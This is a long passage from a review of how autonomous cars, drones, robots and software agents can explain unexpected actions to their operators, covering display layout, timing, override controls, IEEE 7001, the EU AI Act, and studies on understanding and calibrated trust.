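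Some facts need few words because the operator can check them by looking. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes tests of a real car on closed roads, in which the interface showed the likely cause of each stop in a phrase such as "Close to another vehicle". It reports that the driver attributed one stop to a traffic cone, while the explanation suggested that the car had detected a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. A driver can compare such a phrase with the road ahead, but a supervisor watching a drone from another building can't, so they need to see where the fact came from and how old it is.

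Layered explanations work much like a conversation. In a dialogue from *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), someone asks a self-driving car why it will change lanes, and the car answers that this will shorten the journey. When asked why, it says that the vehicle ahead will be slower, and when asked why again, it predicts that this vehicle will slow down and turn right. The chat interface for underwater vehicles by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues similarly explains the purpose of a GPS fix only when the user asks a follow-up question.

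People open the deeper layers of a display only if they already suspect something. A passenger who believes the report of an accident has no reason to press "Why?" twice, and so won't discover that the report is 30 minutes old. Anything that should make the operator doubt the action therefore belongs in the first layer, including an old report, two sensors that disagree or a missing reason. For most other cases, a good compromise is to show the action and the deciding fact on the first line and let a single press open all three panels.

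This advice comes from reasoning about the operator's task. The timing studies below did not compare separate panels with a single sentence containing the same information.

### Which part comes first

An operator who has to respond should see the action first. If a car is about to hand over control, "Take over now" has to come before the reason, because the driver needs only the instruction to act. Similarly, a supervisor with several drones needs to know which drone has done what before deciding whether to read on.

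An operator may judge a proposal better after seeing the context. Suppose a drone requests permission to cross a no-fly zone. If the request opens with "Cross the no-fly zone?", the operator may read everything after it as an argument for saying yes. The display could instead start with a neutral heading, such as "Route decision for Drone 4", because facts are hard to interpret without knowing which decision they concern. It could then list the facts: a 20% risk of losing the drone in the wind, a no-fly order on the alternative route, and a 45-minute journey if the drone waits. This order lets the operator form an opinion before reading the drone's proposal.

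Experiments on spoken messages in cars don't establish whether the action or the reason should come first. The University of Michigan study described below used both orders, giving the reason first in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." and the action first in "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." An earlier experiment on automatic braking varied whether the car gave the action, the reason or both, but not their order. Whichever order a designer chooses, keeping each part in the same place should at least let operators learn where to look.

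### Text, speech, maps and timelines

Speech reaches people who are looking elsewhere, so it is useful for announcing an action and perhaps one fact. But listeners can't skim it or go back to a number they missed. At 150 words a minute, the 28 words in the panels would take about 11 seconds to hear, compared with 7 to read. Text is better for the rationale because comparing 25 minutes with 35 is easier when both figures stay on the screen.

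A map suits context that depends on location. For the detour, it could show both roads and the site of the accident, so that the passenger sees how the detour relates to the accident. But a map doesn't show that the car is trying to save time. An accident symbol also looks equally certain whether the report is 4 minutes old or 40, so the report's age should appear next to it.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews several studies of how people in vehicles like to receive explanations. In one virtual reality study that compared light, sound, text, vibration and highlighted objects, users preferred light or highlighted objects for explanations given in advance. They were dissatisfied with text and found sound disturbing over time. In another study, a coloured light bar and a windscreen display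 informed passengers without disturbing what they were doing.

These preferences suit passengers who mainly want reassurance that the car has detected something. A light bar can't explain why Mill Lane should be faster, so a passenger who wants to check the decision still needs text or speech. For urgent requests to take over, Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a simulator study in which combining sound, visuals and vibration worked well. They also stress that people with impaired sight or hearing need other forms, such as braille, so the software should store the explanation as text it can convert rather than as a finished picture.

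A timeline is most useful when the operator was away and has to reconstruct what happened. Nakano and Goodrich, in *Graphical Narrative Interfaces*, give the example of a rover on another planet whose camera fails briefly and then recovers. An ordinary interface might raise an alarm, but the supervising astronaut could easily be busy. Later, the astronaut finds a log entry and has to work out why the camera failed and whether the rover missed anything important.

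Their prototype links a timeline, a map and a box of automatically written summaries. Selecting an event in one highlights it in the others, so the user can compare where and when the rover was supposed to act with where and when it did. Right-clicking opens the details, and a separate panel filters out events the user doesn't need. A mission manager might start with how many waypoints the rover reached, while a scientist might look only at a failed experiment.

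The design suits a three-part display quite well. The timeline shows the action and the order of events, the map shows part of the context, and the text can explain how one event led to another. But Nakano and Goodrich designed it for one person and one rover, and they had not yet tested it on users. With a team of robots, the timeline would need a row for each robot and some way to show that one robot's action caused another's. In the earlier example, a drone fights a fire so that Drone 17 can leave, and a supervisor looking at only one row would miss the reason.

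### Before the action, after it or on request

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes in a fully self-driving car. On every drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route or stopping for a police vehicle. Depending on the drive, it gave no explanation, explained each action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or explained its plan and then asked for permission.

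Participants in the study by Du and colleagues gave the car their highest trust ratings when it explained its actions beforehand. When the researchers averaged the ratings for explanations before and after the action, they found no significant difference from the drive without explanations, so an explanation seems to help trust only if it comes early enough. In *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, Newman quotes Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, who compares explaining beforehand to a friend calling ahead to say they're running late instead of making excuses afterwards. Timing made no significant difference to anxiety or mental workload.

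There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. First, the drives differed in their events as well as in the timing of the explanation, so some of the difference in trust may come from how alarming the events were. For example, the car that explained beforehand met an oversized vehicle, while the one that explained afterwards swerved around a truck that had stopped abruptly. Second, all of the car's actions were sensible, so the study can't show whether an early explanation helps people catch a bad decision.

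*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes a study at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) of drivers who had to take over from the car. In the study, 23 people played a puzzle game on a tablet while a simulated car drove them towards a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone was the signal to take over. In some conditions, the car also gave a warning 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation of the danger, or both. Participants ranked the four versions and rated how rushed they felt on a 20-point scale.

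| What the driver heard | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| The beep, then an explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| A short general warning, then the beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| A warning with an explanation, then the beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Most of the improvement in ranking came from the early warning. Adding an explanation barely changed the ranking, and the difference was not statistically significant. People also seem to have felt more rushed with the explanation than with the short warning, although Wiehr and colleagues don't report a test comparing the two. Eight participants said the version with the explanation took too long or gave too much information.

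The length of the message probably explains much of this. The example explanation, which is about a car that keeps changing lanes, is 35 words long in English translation, and the instruction to take over comes only in the last sentence. At 150 words a minute, it would last 14 seconds, almost the entire time between the beep and the construction zone. One participant who heard it after the beep knew at first that they had to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me." A shorter message that started with the instruction might have worked better.

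Trust scores did not differ significantly between the four versions. The researchers planned for 48 participants but had to stop at 23 because of the pandemic, and all 23 were in their twenties, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

*Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared a robot that always explained itself with one that did so on request and one that never did. Participants watched live video from the robot as it searched a partly collapsed building in the game Minecraft. They tracked its position and marked victims and damage on a paper floor plan. The "robot" was a researcher who sent scripted messages and sometimes departed from the search plan, for example by skipping rooms the team had already searched.

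In pilot tests, most participants in the on-request condition never asked for anything. Chiou and colleagues therefore added a fourth condition, in which the robot again explained only on request but participants first practiced asking it questions. This produced more communication than automatic explanations but did not improve the team's performance or their shared understanding of the situation. Both were best when the robot volunteered information and gave a moderate number of explanations.

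Chiou and colleagues suggest that asking for information takes more work than receiving it unasked. A person who asks has to decide what they need to know, put it into words, send the question and watch for the answer before processing it, instead of just noticing the information and processing it. This is a good argument for triggers, and it also counts against layered displays that hide important information behind a button. However, the robot made no mistakes, so again the study doesn't show which approach is best when the system is wrong.

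### When there is no time to read

In an emergency, the system should act before it explains. If a car gave seven seconds' warning before braking for a pedestrian, it would hit the pedestrian. It can brake, show "Braked for pedestrian", and give the rest of the explanation once it has stopped or the road is clear.

If the operator has to act, the message must be short enough to leave time for the action. Wiehr and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers in which drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and took 3.0 seconds to react. The remaining 3.4 seconds is enough for about eight spoken words, but the driver also has to brake or steer in that time. "Take over: car stopped ahead" takes about two seconds to say and contains the instruction and the one fact the driver needs.

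The system can explain some actions in advance, when the operator is less busy. A car could tell the driver at the start of a trip that it will hand over control wherever roadworks hide the lane markings. If this happens half an hour later, the message "Take over: no lane markings" would be enough, because the driver already knows the rule. This works only if the designers foresaw the situation and the operator remembers the explanation.

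An explanation after the event is still useful, even though it didn't raise trust in the Michigan study. Du and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explaining a takeover request afterwards did not significantly increase trust either, but made people feel they better understood the system and the reasons for the request. A later explanation can also help the operator decide what to do next. After an emergency stop, for example, a driver needs to know whether the car stopped for a real pedestrian or a shadow before switching the automation back on.

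AI agents on computers, by contrast, usually don't have to act within seconds. Before deleting a database, an agent can wait an hour for somebody to read its explanation, and continue with harmless steps in the meantime.

### Controls beside the explanation

An operator who spots a problem needs a way to fix it, ideally next to the part of the display that revealed it. The claims by Myers and Gervasio include a system that changes its action in response to the user's input, but the right change depends on what was wrong. For the detour, the action panel could have a "Return to Station Road" button. The context panel could have a "The road is clear" button, which would make the car discard the accident report and recalculate. The rationale panel could let the passenger change the goal from the fastest route to one that passes the parcel shop. This is one of the better practical arguments for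 separate panels, since the system couldn't determine what the operator objected to from a single "Overrule" button next to a sentence.

Button labels should name the result. "Return to Station Road" is clearer than "Overrule", and it lets the passenger notice if the car has misunderstood which road they wanted. The display should also state what happens if nobody responds. A car that is already on Mill Lane can reasonably carry on, but if an agent asks to delete a database and gets no answer, it should leave the database alone.

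Asking for approval also has drawbacks. In the Michigan study, participants gave the car that asked for permission lower trust ratings than the car that explained its plan and went ahead, and considered it less intelligent, but they ranked it higher for trust than the car that stayed silent or explained afterwards. Du and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the question as a sign that the car didn't know what to do, or found it tiring to keep making decisions. For easily reversible actions, it may be better to announce the plan and offer a way to stop it. Approval makes more sense for the few actions that could do lasting damage.

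The label on an undo button should include any time limit and any effect that undoing won't reverse, for example "Cancel the sale (the buyer has already seen your address)".

The simplest way to ask for a reason is a "why did you do that?" button. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, note that several researchers and the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems have called for robots to have one. Their prototype is for belief-desire-intention agents, like Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot. It answers from a trace of events, such as the agent selecting a plan or changing its beliefs.

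Suppose a user presses the button when a kitchen robot opens the dishwasher. The software finds the action in the trace and looks for the plan it belongs to. It might answer that the robot opened the dishwasher as part of a plan to store a used cup. If the user asks why the robot adopted that plan, the software goes back to an earlier event, such as the robot detecting a cup on the table. A dictionary written for each application turns the program's logical terms into ordinary phrases.

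This gets harder when a robot switches between tasks. If it answers the front door between picking up the cup and opening the dishwasher, the most recent entry in the trace has nothing to do with the cup. Koeman and colleagues therefore number each of the robot's intentions, so the software can match an action with its plan rather than with whatever happened just before. The robot may also have moved on by the time somebody presses the button, so "that" should refer to an action displayed next to the button.

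Typed questions are more flexible, but they can contain mistakes. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the example of a passenger who asks why the car is turning left when it is turning right. A good answer would correct the passenger first. The researchers tested a model that answers questions about images, using five driving scenes. It seemed to handle ordinary questions correctly but failed on misleading ones like this. A button attached to a recorded action avoids the problem but can't cover everything an operator might want to ask. A display could add a few prepared questions, such as "Why not wait?", and leave typed questions for when there is more time.

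### What the IEEE standard and EU law require

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, for different groups, including users, accident investigators and the general public. Whoever specifies a system chooses the levels. For users, the lower levels concern documentation and training. Level 3 requires a function that gives a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done, essentially a "why did you do that?" button. Level 4 adds answers about what the system would do in a given situation, and level 5 requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

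A higher level isn't necessarily better for every operator, given how much constant commentary interrupted passengers in the study by Hamid and colleagues. A system could still meet level 5 sensibly by adapting how much it explains.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers have to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

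- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't require a display to separate context from rationale, or to explain every unexpected action. A three-part display could help with the first three items, and the controls beside it could help with the other two. A stop button alone would not be enough, because an operator who can't interpret what the system is doing won't know when to press it.

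These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not directly apply to many of the systems in which surprising actions are most dangerous. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the Act only requires lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. The Act also does not classify an AI agent that sells a keyboard or rebuilds a cloud environment as high-risk merely because it acts on its own. For now, the agent's developer decides whether to include an explanation and a working stop button.

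## How the display affects understanding and performance

An explanation can make operators feel informed without helping them understand the system, and operators who understand it may still do the wrong thing. For example, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study overlooked errors when they chose the more helpful explanations. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how useful people find a display, whether they can answer questions about the system correctly, and whether they act well.

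Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, similarly distinguish between good explanations, situation awareness, and performance. Good explanations support situation awareness, and good performance requires it but also depends on other factors. They give the example of a medical imaging system that gets more accurate in a way that makes its errors harder for a doctor to notice, so the doctor and the software together might do worse.

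Studies also use "how", "why" and "context" to mean different things, so comparing their results requires checking what each message contained.

### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages that gave the action, the context or both. Sixty-four students drove a 12-km course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The car braked automatically if something like debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, but the students otherwise drove manually. When the car braked, one group of 16 heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" and a fourth heard no message.

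Koo and colleagues call "Car is braking" a "how" message and "Obstacle ahead" a "why" message. In a three-part display, the "how" message would be the action and the "why" message would be the context, since an obstacle is a fact the driver can check by looking. None of the messages included the rationale (the car brakes to avoid a collision), which drivers could easily guess.

Drivers who heard only the action message went over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both messages did so least often, 1.06 times on average. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence. According to the abstract, "why" information led to better driving, but this seems true only in comparison with the action message alone. Koo and colleagues don't report a direct test of the combined message against silence.

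They suggest that the message "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave all the driving to the car, even though it wasn't steering. This is plausible, but they didn't measure who the drivers thought was in charge.

The result needs repeating before designers rely on it. Of the six driving measures, only road-edge excursions differed, while collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs and driving time did not. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would reach the usual 5% significance level about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The reported statistic, *F*(1,60) = 6.92, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.011, which is above the threshold of 0.008 set by a standard correction for six tests (0.05 ÷ 6). But the gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is large, about 1.3 times the typical spread within the two groups, so the effect may well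 be real.

According to the text, drivers who heard both messages reported the most negative feelings, and those who heard only "Obstacle ahead" were the least anxious. The published scores don't match this. The emotion score is supposed to be the average of three ratings from 1 to 10, reversed so that a higher score means a better mood. But the group with the worst mood has the higher score, 15.57 against 11.75, and an average of these ratings can't exceed 10. The scores are probably unreversed sums, in which case the text is right about who felt worse. The reported significance level of *p* < 0.001 is wrong either way, because *F*(1,60) = 5.90 gives a *p*-value of about 0.018.

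Koo and colleagues blame the bad mood on having too much to process while driving. Timing may also have contributed. At 150 words a minute, the seven-word message lasts nearly three seconds, but the alert and the braking were only about one second apart, so the car must have been braking before the message ended.

If the result holds, a designer who relied on drivers' preferences would choose "Obstacle ahead" instead of the version associated with the best driving.

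### What people rate as useful

The survey behind Wang and colleagues' household-robot algorithms covered a wider range of content. Thirty-three people from academic institutions read descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something they probably wouldn't expect. For each description, they rated their surprise, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations from 1 to 5.

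| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness | Part of a three-part display |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 1.53 | Action |
| The overall goal | 1.59 | Rationale |
| The robot's current intentions, at length | 3.34 | Mostly rationale and planned actions |
| The robot's current beliefs, at length | 3.88 | Mostly context |
| The key facts and an unnecessary action | 4.06 | Context, with extra detail about the action |
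| The key facts | 4.38 | Context, with some rationale |

The action scored badly partly because participants had just read what the robot did. The goal probably scored badly for a similar reason, since the description had already named the household task. This may explain why the result differs from that of the study by Gyevnar and colleagues, in which people preferred explanations that mentioned a purpose. Someone who has asked a robot to clear the table already knows its goal, unlike someone watching an animated car.

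Wang and colleagues describe the highest-rated explanations as stating both the intention behind the confusing action and the facts that mattered. The ratings therefore support giving the deciding facts with a short reason, but they don't show that an operator can do without the rationale. Participants also preferred too much information to too little, at least when they could read at their own pace.

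Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.30. (Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 75% chance is odds of 3.) If the model used ratings from 1 to 5, its published estimates imply that 42% of people who weren't surprised at all would still want an explanation, compared with 89% of those at the midpoint of the scale.

The analysis used 120 answers from 33 people, and Wang and colleagues report no adjustment for multiple answers from the same person. A person who always wants explanations contributes several yeses, which a standard regression treats as if they came from different people. The reported 95% confidence interval for the multiplier, 1.93 to 5.62, is therefore probably too narrow. A larger problem is that all of this evidence comes from written scenarios with one still image, in which nobody had to use an explanation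 to do anything.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested whether explanations help people diagnose a problem. Their simulated robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, but one of six faults stopped it. Seventy people recruited online watched the robot fail and had to identify the cause and suggest a fix. They did this for six failures without any help, then for twelve more under one of five conditions:

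- no explanation
- the failed action, for example "Robot could not find the object"
- the failed action and its context, for example that the object was hidden from view
- the failed action and the last successful one, for example that the robot had finished scanning the objects around it
- the failed action, its context and the last successful action

Participants were significantly better at finding the cause when the explanation included context than when they had no explanation or one that covered only actions. The benefit of context for choosing a fix was less clear. Das and colleagues report a significant improvement over no explanation, but not over explanations without context. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), which covers an earlier study with a similar task, reports that context led to better choices of fix than either alternative.

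Das and colleagues recommend including the last successful action too, but their evidence for this is weaker. Explanations that included it were better than no explanation, but about half of the people who saw them also got the context. Das and colleagues report no significant difference in the comparison that matters, between explanations that included the action and explanations that left it out.

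Explanations with both context and history helped most clearly with faults inside the robot, such as a software error, which participants couldn't see in the pictures. A person who can see that a bottle is blocking the milk needs less help. Operators in another building see very little of the robot's surroundings, so they might benefit from context for outside causes too.

In a second study, a neural network wrote the explanations. The 41 participants saw the robot in an office instead of a kitchen, and the network's explanations improved their diagnoses about as much as hand-written ones. But with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Das and colleagues had trained ten versions of the network and chosen the one that did best on the office scenes, so it might do worse in another new room. On average, the ten versions got 82% of the office explanations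 right. One error was describing a hidden object as too far away, which could lead a helper to move the object closer when something was blocking the robot's view.

These failures are simpler than the detour in that they involve no choice to justify. A robot that can't find the milk hasn't decided to leave it on the table. The study therefore supports showing context but provides little evidence about showing rationale.

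### Showing the situation the system expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) used pictures to explain an agent's unexpected actions. The agent had learned by trial and error to make coffee in a game. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed or wasted effort. The explanation was a picture of the scene in which the agent would supposedly have done the right thing.

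The method depends on a world model, which is software that predicts how an action will change the world. If *sₜ* is the current state and *aₜ* the action, the world model estimates Pr(*sₜ*₊₁ | *sₜ*, *aₜ*), the probability of each possible next state. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which estimates Pr(*sₜ* | *sₜ*₊₁, *aₜ*), the probability of each possible earlier state. To explain an unexpected action, the software works as follows:

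1. Take the action that the user expected.
2. Use the world model to predict the state that this action would have produced.
3. Use the reverse model to generate a state that could have come before it.
4. Show a picture of that state next to the actual one.

Suppose the agent walks past a microwave to an empty corner. If the generated picture shows a stove in that corner, the user can see that the agent was looking for a stove that somebody has moved. In a three-part display, the picture would add to the context by showing what the system expected next to what it found.

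The researchers randomly assigned 37 people to see the generated pictures and 33 not to see them. Both groups watched a video of the agent and saw four snapshots from it. They then described the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being right.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
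|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The combined analysis treats 280 answers from 70 people as independent, but the difference was also significant within each scenario, where each person answered only once. Besides answering correctly more often, the group with the pictures was more satisfied and reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Both groups took about the same time per scenario, 3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without.

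The task favoured this kind of explanation. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so the generated picture would tend to show the kitchen before they altered it. Participants could find the cause by spotting what had changed, and an ordinary picture of the original kitchen might have worked just as well. In a more varied environment, several quite different scenes could have led to the expected action, and the software would have to choose which one to show.

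The method also doesn't guarantee that the agent would have acted as expected in the generated scene. The reverse model has learned what usually came before an action, which is not necessarily what caused the agent to choose it. A designer could check by running the agent in that scene. Singh and colleagues hope the pictures would help people repair the kitchen and get the agent working, but they didn't ask participants to do this.

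### Three levels of transparency

Many experiments on supervising drones and ground robots use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Its three levels are modelled on the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). The invented examples in the table describe a robot that takes a longer path than a soldier expected.

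| Level | What the operator sees | Example | Part of a three-part display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and planned actions | "Going to checkpoint 3 by the north path" | Action, plus the goal from the rationale |
| 2 | The system's reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Rough ground on the south path could cause overheating" | Context and rationale together |
| 3 | Predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Arrival in 12 to 18 minutes" | None |

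Level 2 includes both context and rationale, so an experiment that adds it to level 1 can't show which of them helped. The levels also place goals differently from the three-part display. Sanneman and Shah move goals to level 2 in their version because a goal helps explain an action, which is closer to how the three-part display uses goals.

Level 3 covers what the automation will do next, which pilots ask about and the three-part display omits. Chen and colleagues don't require all three levels in every situation. When time is short, an operator may be able to decide from the proposed action and its likely result alone.

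A display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot, shows possible routes on a satellite map, with icons for needs, hazards and affordances (conditions that help the robot). A blue icon with a phone mast means that the robot needs information about signal strength. A hazard icon might warn that rough terrain could make it overheat, and a green eye means that nothing will block its view. For level 3, the proposed design uses triangles to show whether a quantity is rising or falling, and an icon's size or opacity to show uncertainty.

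The icons present context compactly, but they leave out much of the rationale. Suppose the robot takes a route with an overheating hazard because the alternative has no radio signal. A soldier can see both problems on the map, but not that the robot ranked losing contact as worse than overheating. The soldier has to infer this from the route, which is difficult if the route itself is unexpected. A short line such as "Keeping radio contact" would be enough to explain the choice.

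Graphics can sometimes show a comparison, though. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display for a team of unmanned vehicles in which a larger icon means that a vehicle can reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. If the software passes over the nearest vehicle, the supervisor can see at a glance that the vehicle lacks the necessary equipment.

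### Performance and workload

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, published in 2016, describes one of the main experiments with the SAT model. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Each participant used three versions of the display that differed in transparency. Performance and ratings of trust and usability improved as the display became more transparent.

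The operators had to notice when the recommendation was wrong, which makes this a more demanding test than a survey or a driving simulation in which the car always brakes for a good reason. But it still can't show whether the operators relied on the facts, the reasons or the predictions.

The squad robot's display has produced similar results for awareness. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports that transparency had a significant effect on situation awareness, which was better with displays that covered the higher levels.

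Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase the operator's workload, and called for experiments to check. The 2017 experiment found no difference in workload. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) had also found none. A possible reason is that reading an explanation takes effort but saves the effort of working out what the robot is doing. People who saw the coffee agent's expected scene had a lower workload, which fits this idea. But the experiments could have missed a real difference, and an operator with more systems to watch may have less attention to spare.

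Two studies that Chen and colleagues cite give better evidence about which content helps. In one, people used a decision aid that took account of travel time, weather and threats. Being busy hurt their performance less when the display also used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each piece of information was. This supports showing facts along with indications of their quality, such as the age of an accident report.

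The other study, on automated air traffic control, found that showing the uncertainty graphically worked better than giving a single probability, either alone or with the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. This is one of the few studies with results that bear directly on rationale, and they aren't encouraging. But the logic behind a probability estimate is quite different from the reason for choosing a route, so this evidence doesn't justify dropping the rationale window.

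Reviews of the wider research disagree about how much transparency helps. Several, including *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), link it to more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or a higher perceived workload. (A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies statistically.) Rajabiyazdi (University of Toronto, 2023) combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

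These findings are compatible. Using automation accurately means accepting its good advice and rejecting its bad advice, while task performance can also include speed or the number of targets found. Large effects in opposite directions can also nearly cancel out in an average. In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, if transparency raised accuracy by 10 percentage points in five and lowered it by 8 points in the other five, the average gain would be only 1 point.

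"Transparency" covers many different additions to a display, from a sensor reading to a prediction. This is the main difficulty for designers, because even a precise average of their effects would not show whether a separate rationale window is worth the space.

### Testing whether operators understand

Asking people how well they understand a system is a poor substitute for testing them. Sanneman and Shah recommend the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which compares what a person believes about a situation with what is true. Researchers usually pause a simulation without warning, hide the screens, and ask questions with known answers. In the detour example, they could ask one question about each part of the display, using the invented travel times from earlier.

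| Question | Part it tests | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which road is the car on? | Action | Mill Lane |
| How much time does the accident add? | Context | 15 minutes |
| Which road would the car take if the accident added only 3 minutes? | Rationale | Station Road, at 23 minutes against 25 |

The last question is the most revealing because its answer isn't on the screen. A passenger who has only memorised "Accident on Station Road" will probably say the car would still avoid the road, but one who has understood that the car compares travel times can work out the answer. Mayne and colleagues use the same principle to test language models' explanations.

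When a system acts on false information, each question about context has two correct answers, one based on the system's data and one based on the facts. During the approach to Schiphol, a pilot would have needed to know both that the autothrottle was using a height of −8 feet and that the aircraft was still well above the ground. Pilots tested only on the system's data could get full marks while believing the false reading. If they were tested only on the actual height, the results would not show whether they understood why the engines were losing power.

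Researchers also need to see what the operator does. A passenger may know the report is out of date and still not press "The road is clear", perhaps because they assume the car has better information. An experiment could record both what passengers understand and how they respond, and include trials in which the detour is a mistake.

To test the three-part display itself, researchers would need to compare separate panels with a single sentence containing the same information, and with panels that leave out the rationale. This study would need to be much larger than most of the studies described here. If people answered 50% of questions correctly with one version and 65% with another, a study that asked each person one question would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Koo and colleagues had 16 per group, and Das and colleagues had 13 to 15 in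 their first study. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of people needed, as long as the analysis accounted for the repeated answers from each person.

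## How the display affects trust and reliance

Operators who understand a system can still trust it too much or too little. SRI's work on explanation aims to stop them from losing trust when a correct action looks wrong. Human-factors researchers usually aim for calibrated trust, which also requires trust to fall when an action is wrong.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what the operator does. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) points out that people tend to rely on automation they trust, but that trust doesn't completely determine reliance. For example, a passenger who distrusts a self-driving car may still let it drive because she doesn't know the city.

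### Two aims for trust

SRI's aim makes most sense for a system that is usually right. Most of its surprising actions will be good, and an operator who mistakes them for faults will overrule sound decisions or switch off useful automation. Gervasio and colleagues are particularly concerned about human-machine teams, where trust directly affects how well people use the machines. Losing trust can also have long-lasting effects, according to research on self-driving cars' mistakes cited in *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024).

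Operators need calibrated trust because part of their job is to catch mistakes. An operator who finds bad actions as acceptable as good ones no longer provides a check. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) states that a safe journey requires calibrated reliance, which requires knowing when to trust the car and when not to. Overruling a good action and accepting a bad one can also differ greatly in the harm they do. Overruling a correct detour might waste 10 minutes, whereas leaving a wrong cut in thrust uncorrected can crash an aircraft.

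Raising trust and supporting appropriate use are compatible aims in principle, and Gervasio and colleagues write that they ultimately want explanations to support "appropriate and effective use". But a designer who checks only whether trust has gone up can't tell whether people are using the system appropriately.

### An example with 100 unexpected actions

Suppose a system takes 100 unexpected actions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the operator can accept or overrule each one. The table uses invented numbers to compare two displays against a baseline with no explanation.

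| Display | Right actions overruled | Wrong actions overruled | Correct decisions | Wrong actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Display A | 5 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 77 | 18 |
| Display B | 10 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 85 | 5 |

Display A achieves SRI's aim almost completely. Compared with no explanation, the operator overrules far fewer right actions and makes 17 more correct decisions, for a total of 77. However, an operator who accepted every action without looking would make 80 correct decisions. With display A, the operator accepts 94% of the right actions and 90% of the wrong ones, so the explanations barely help to tell them apart. With display B, those figures are 88% and only 25%.

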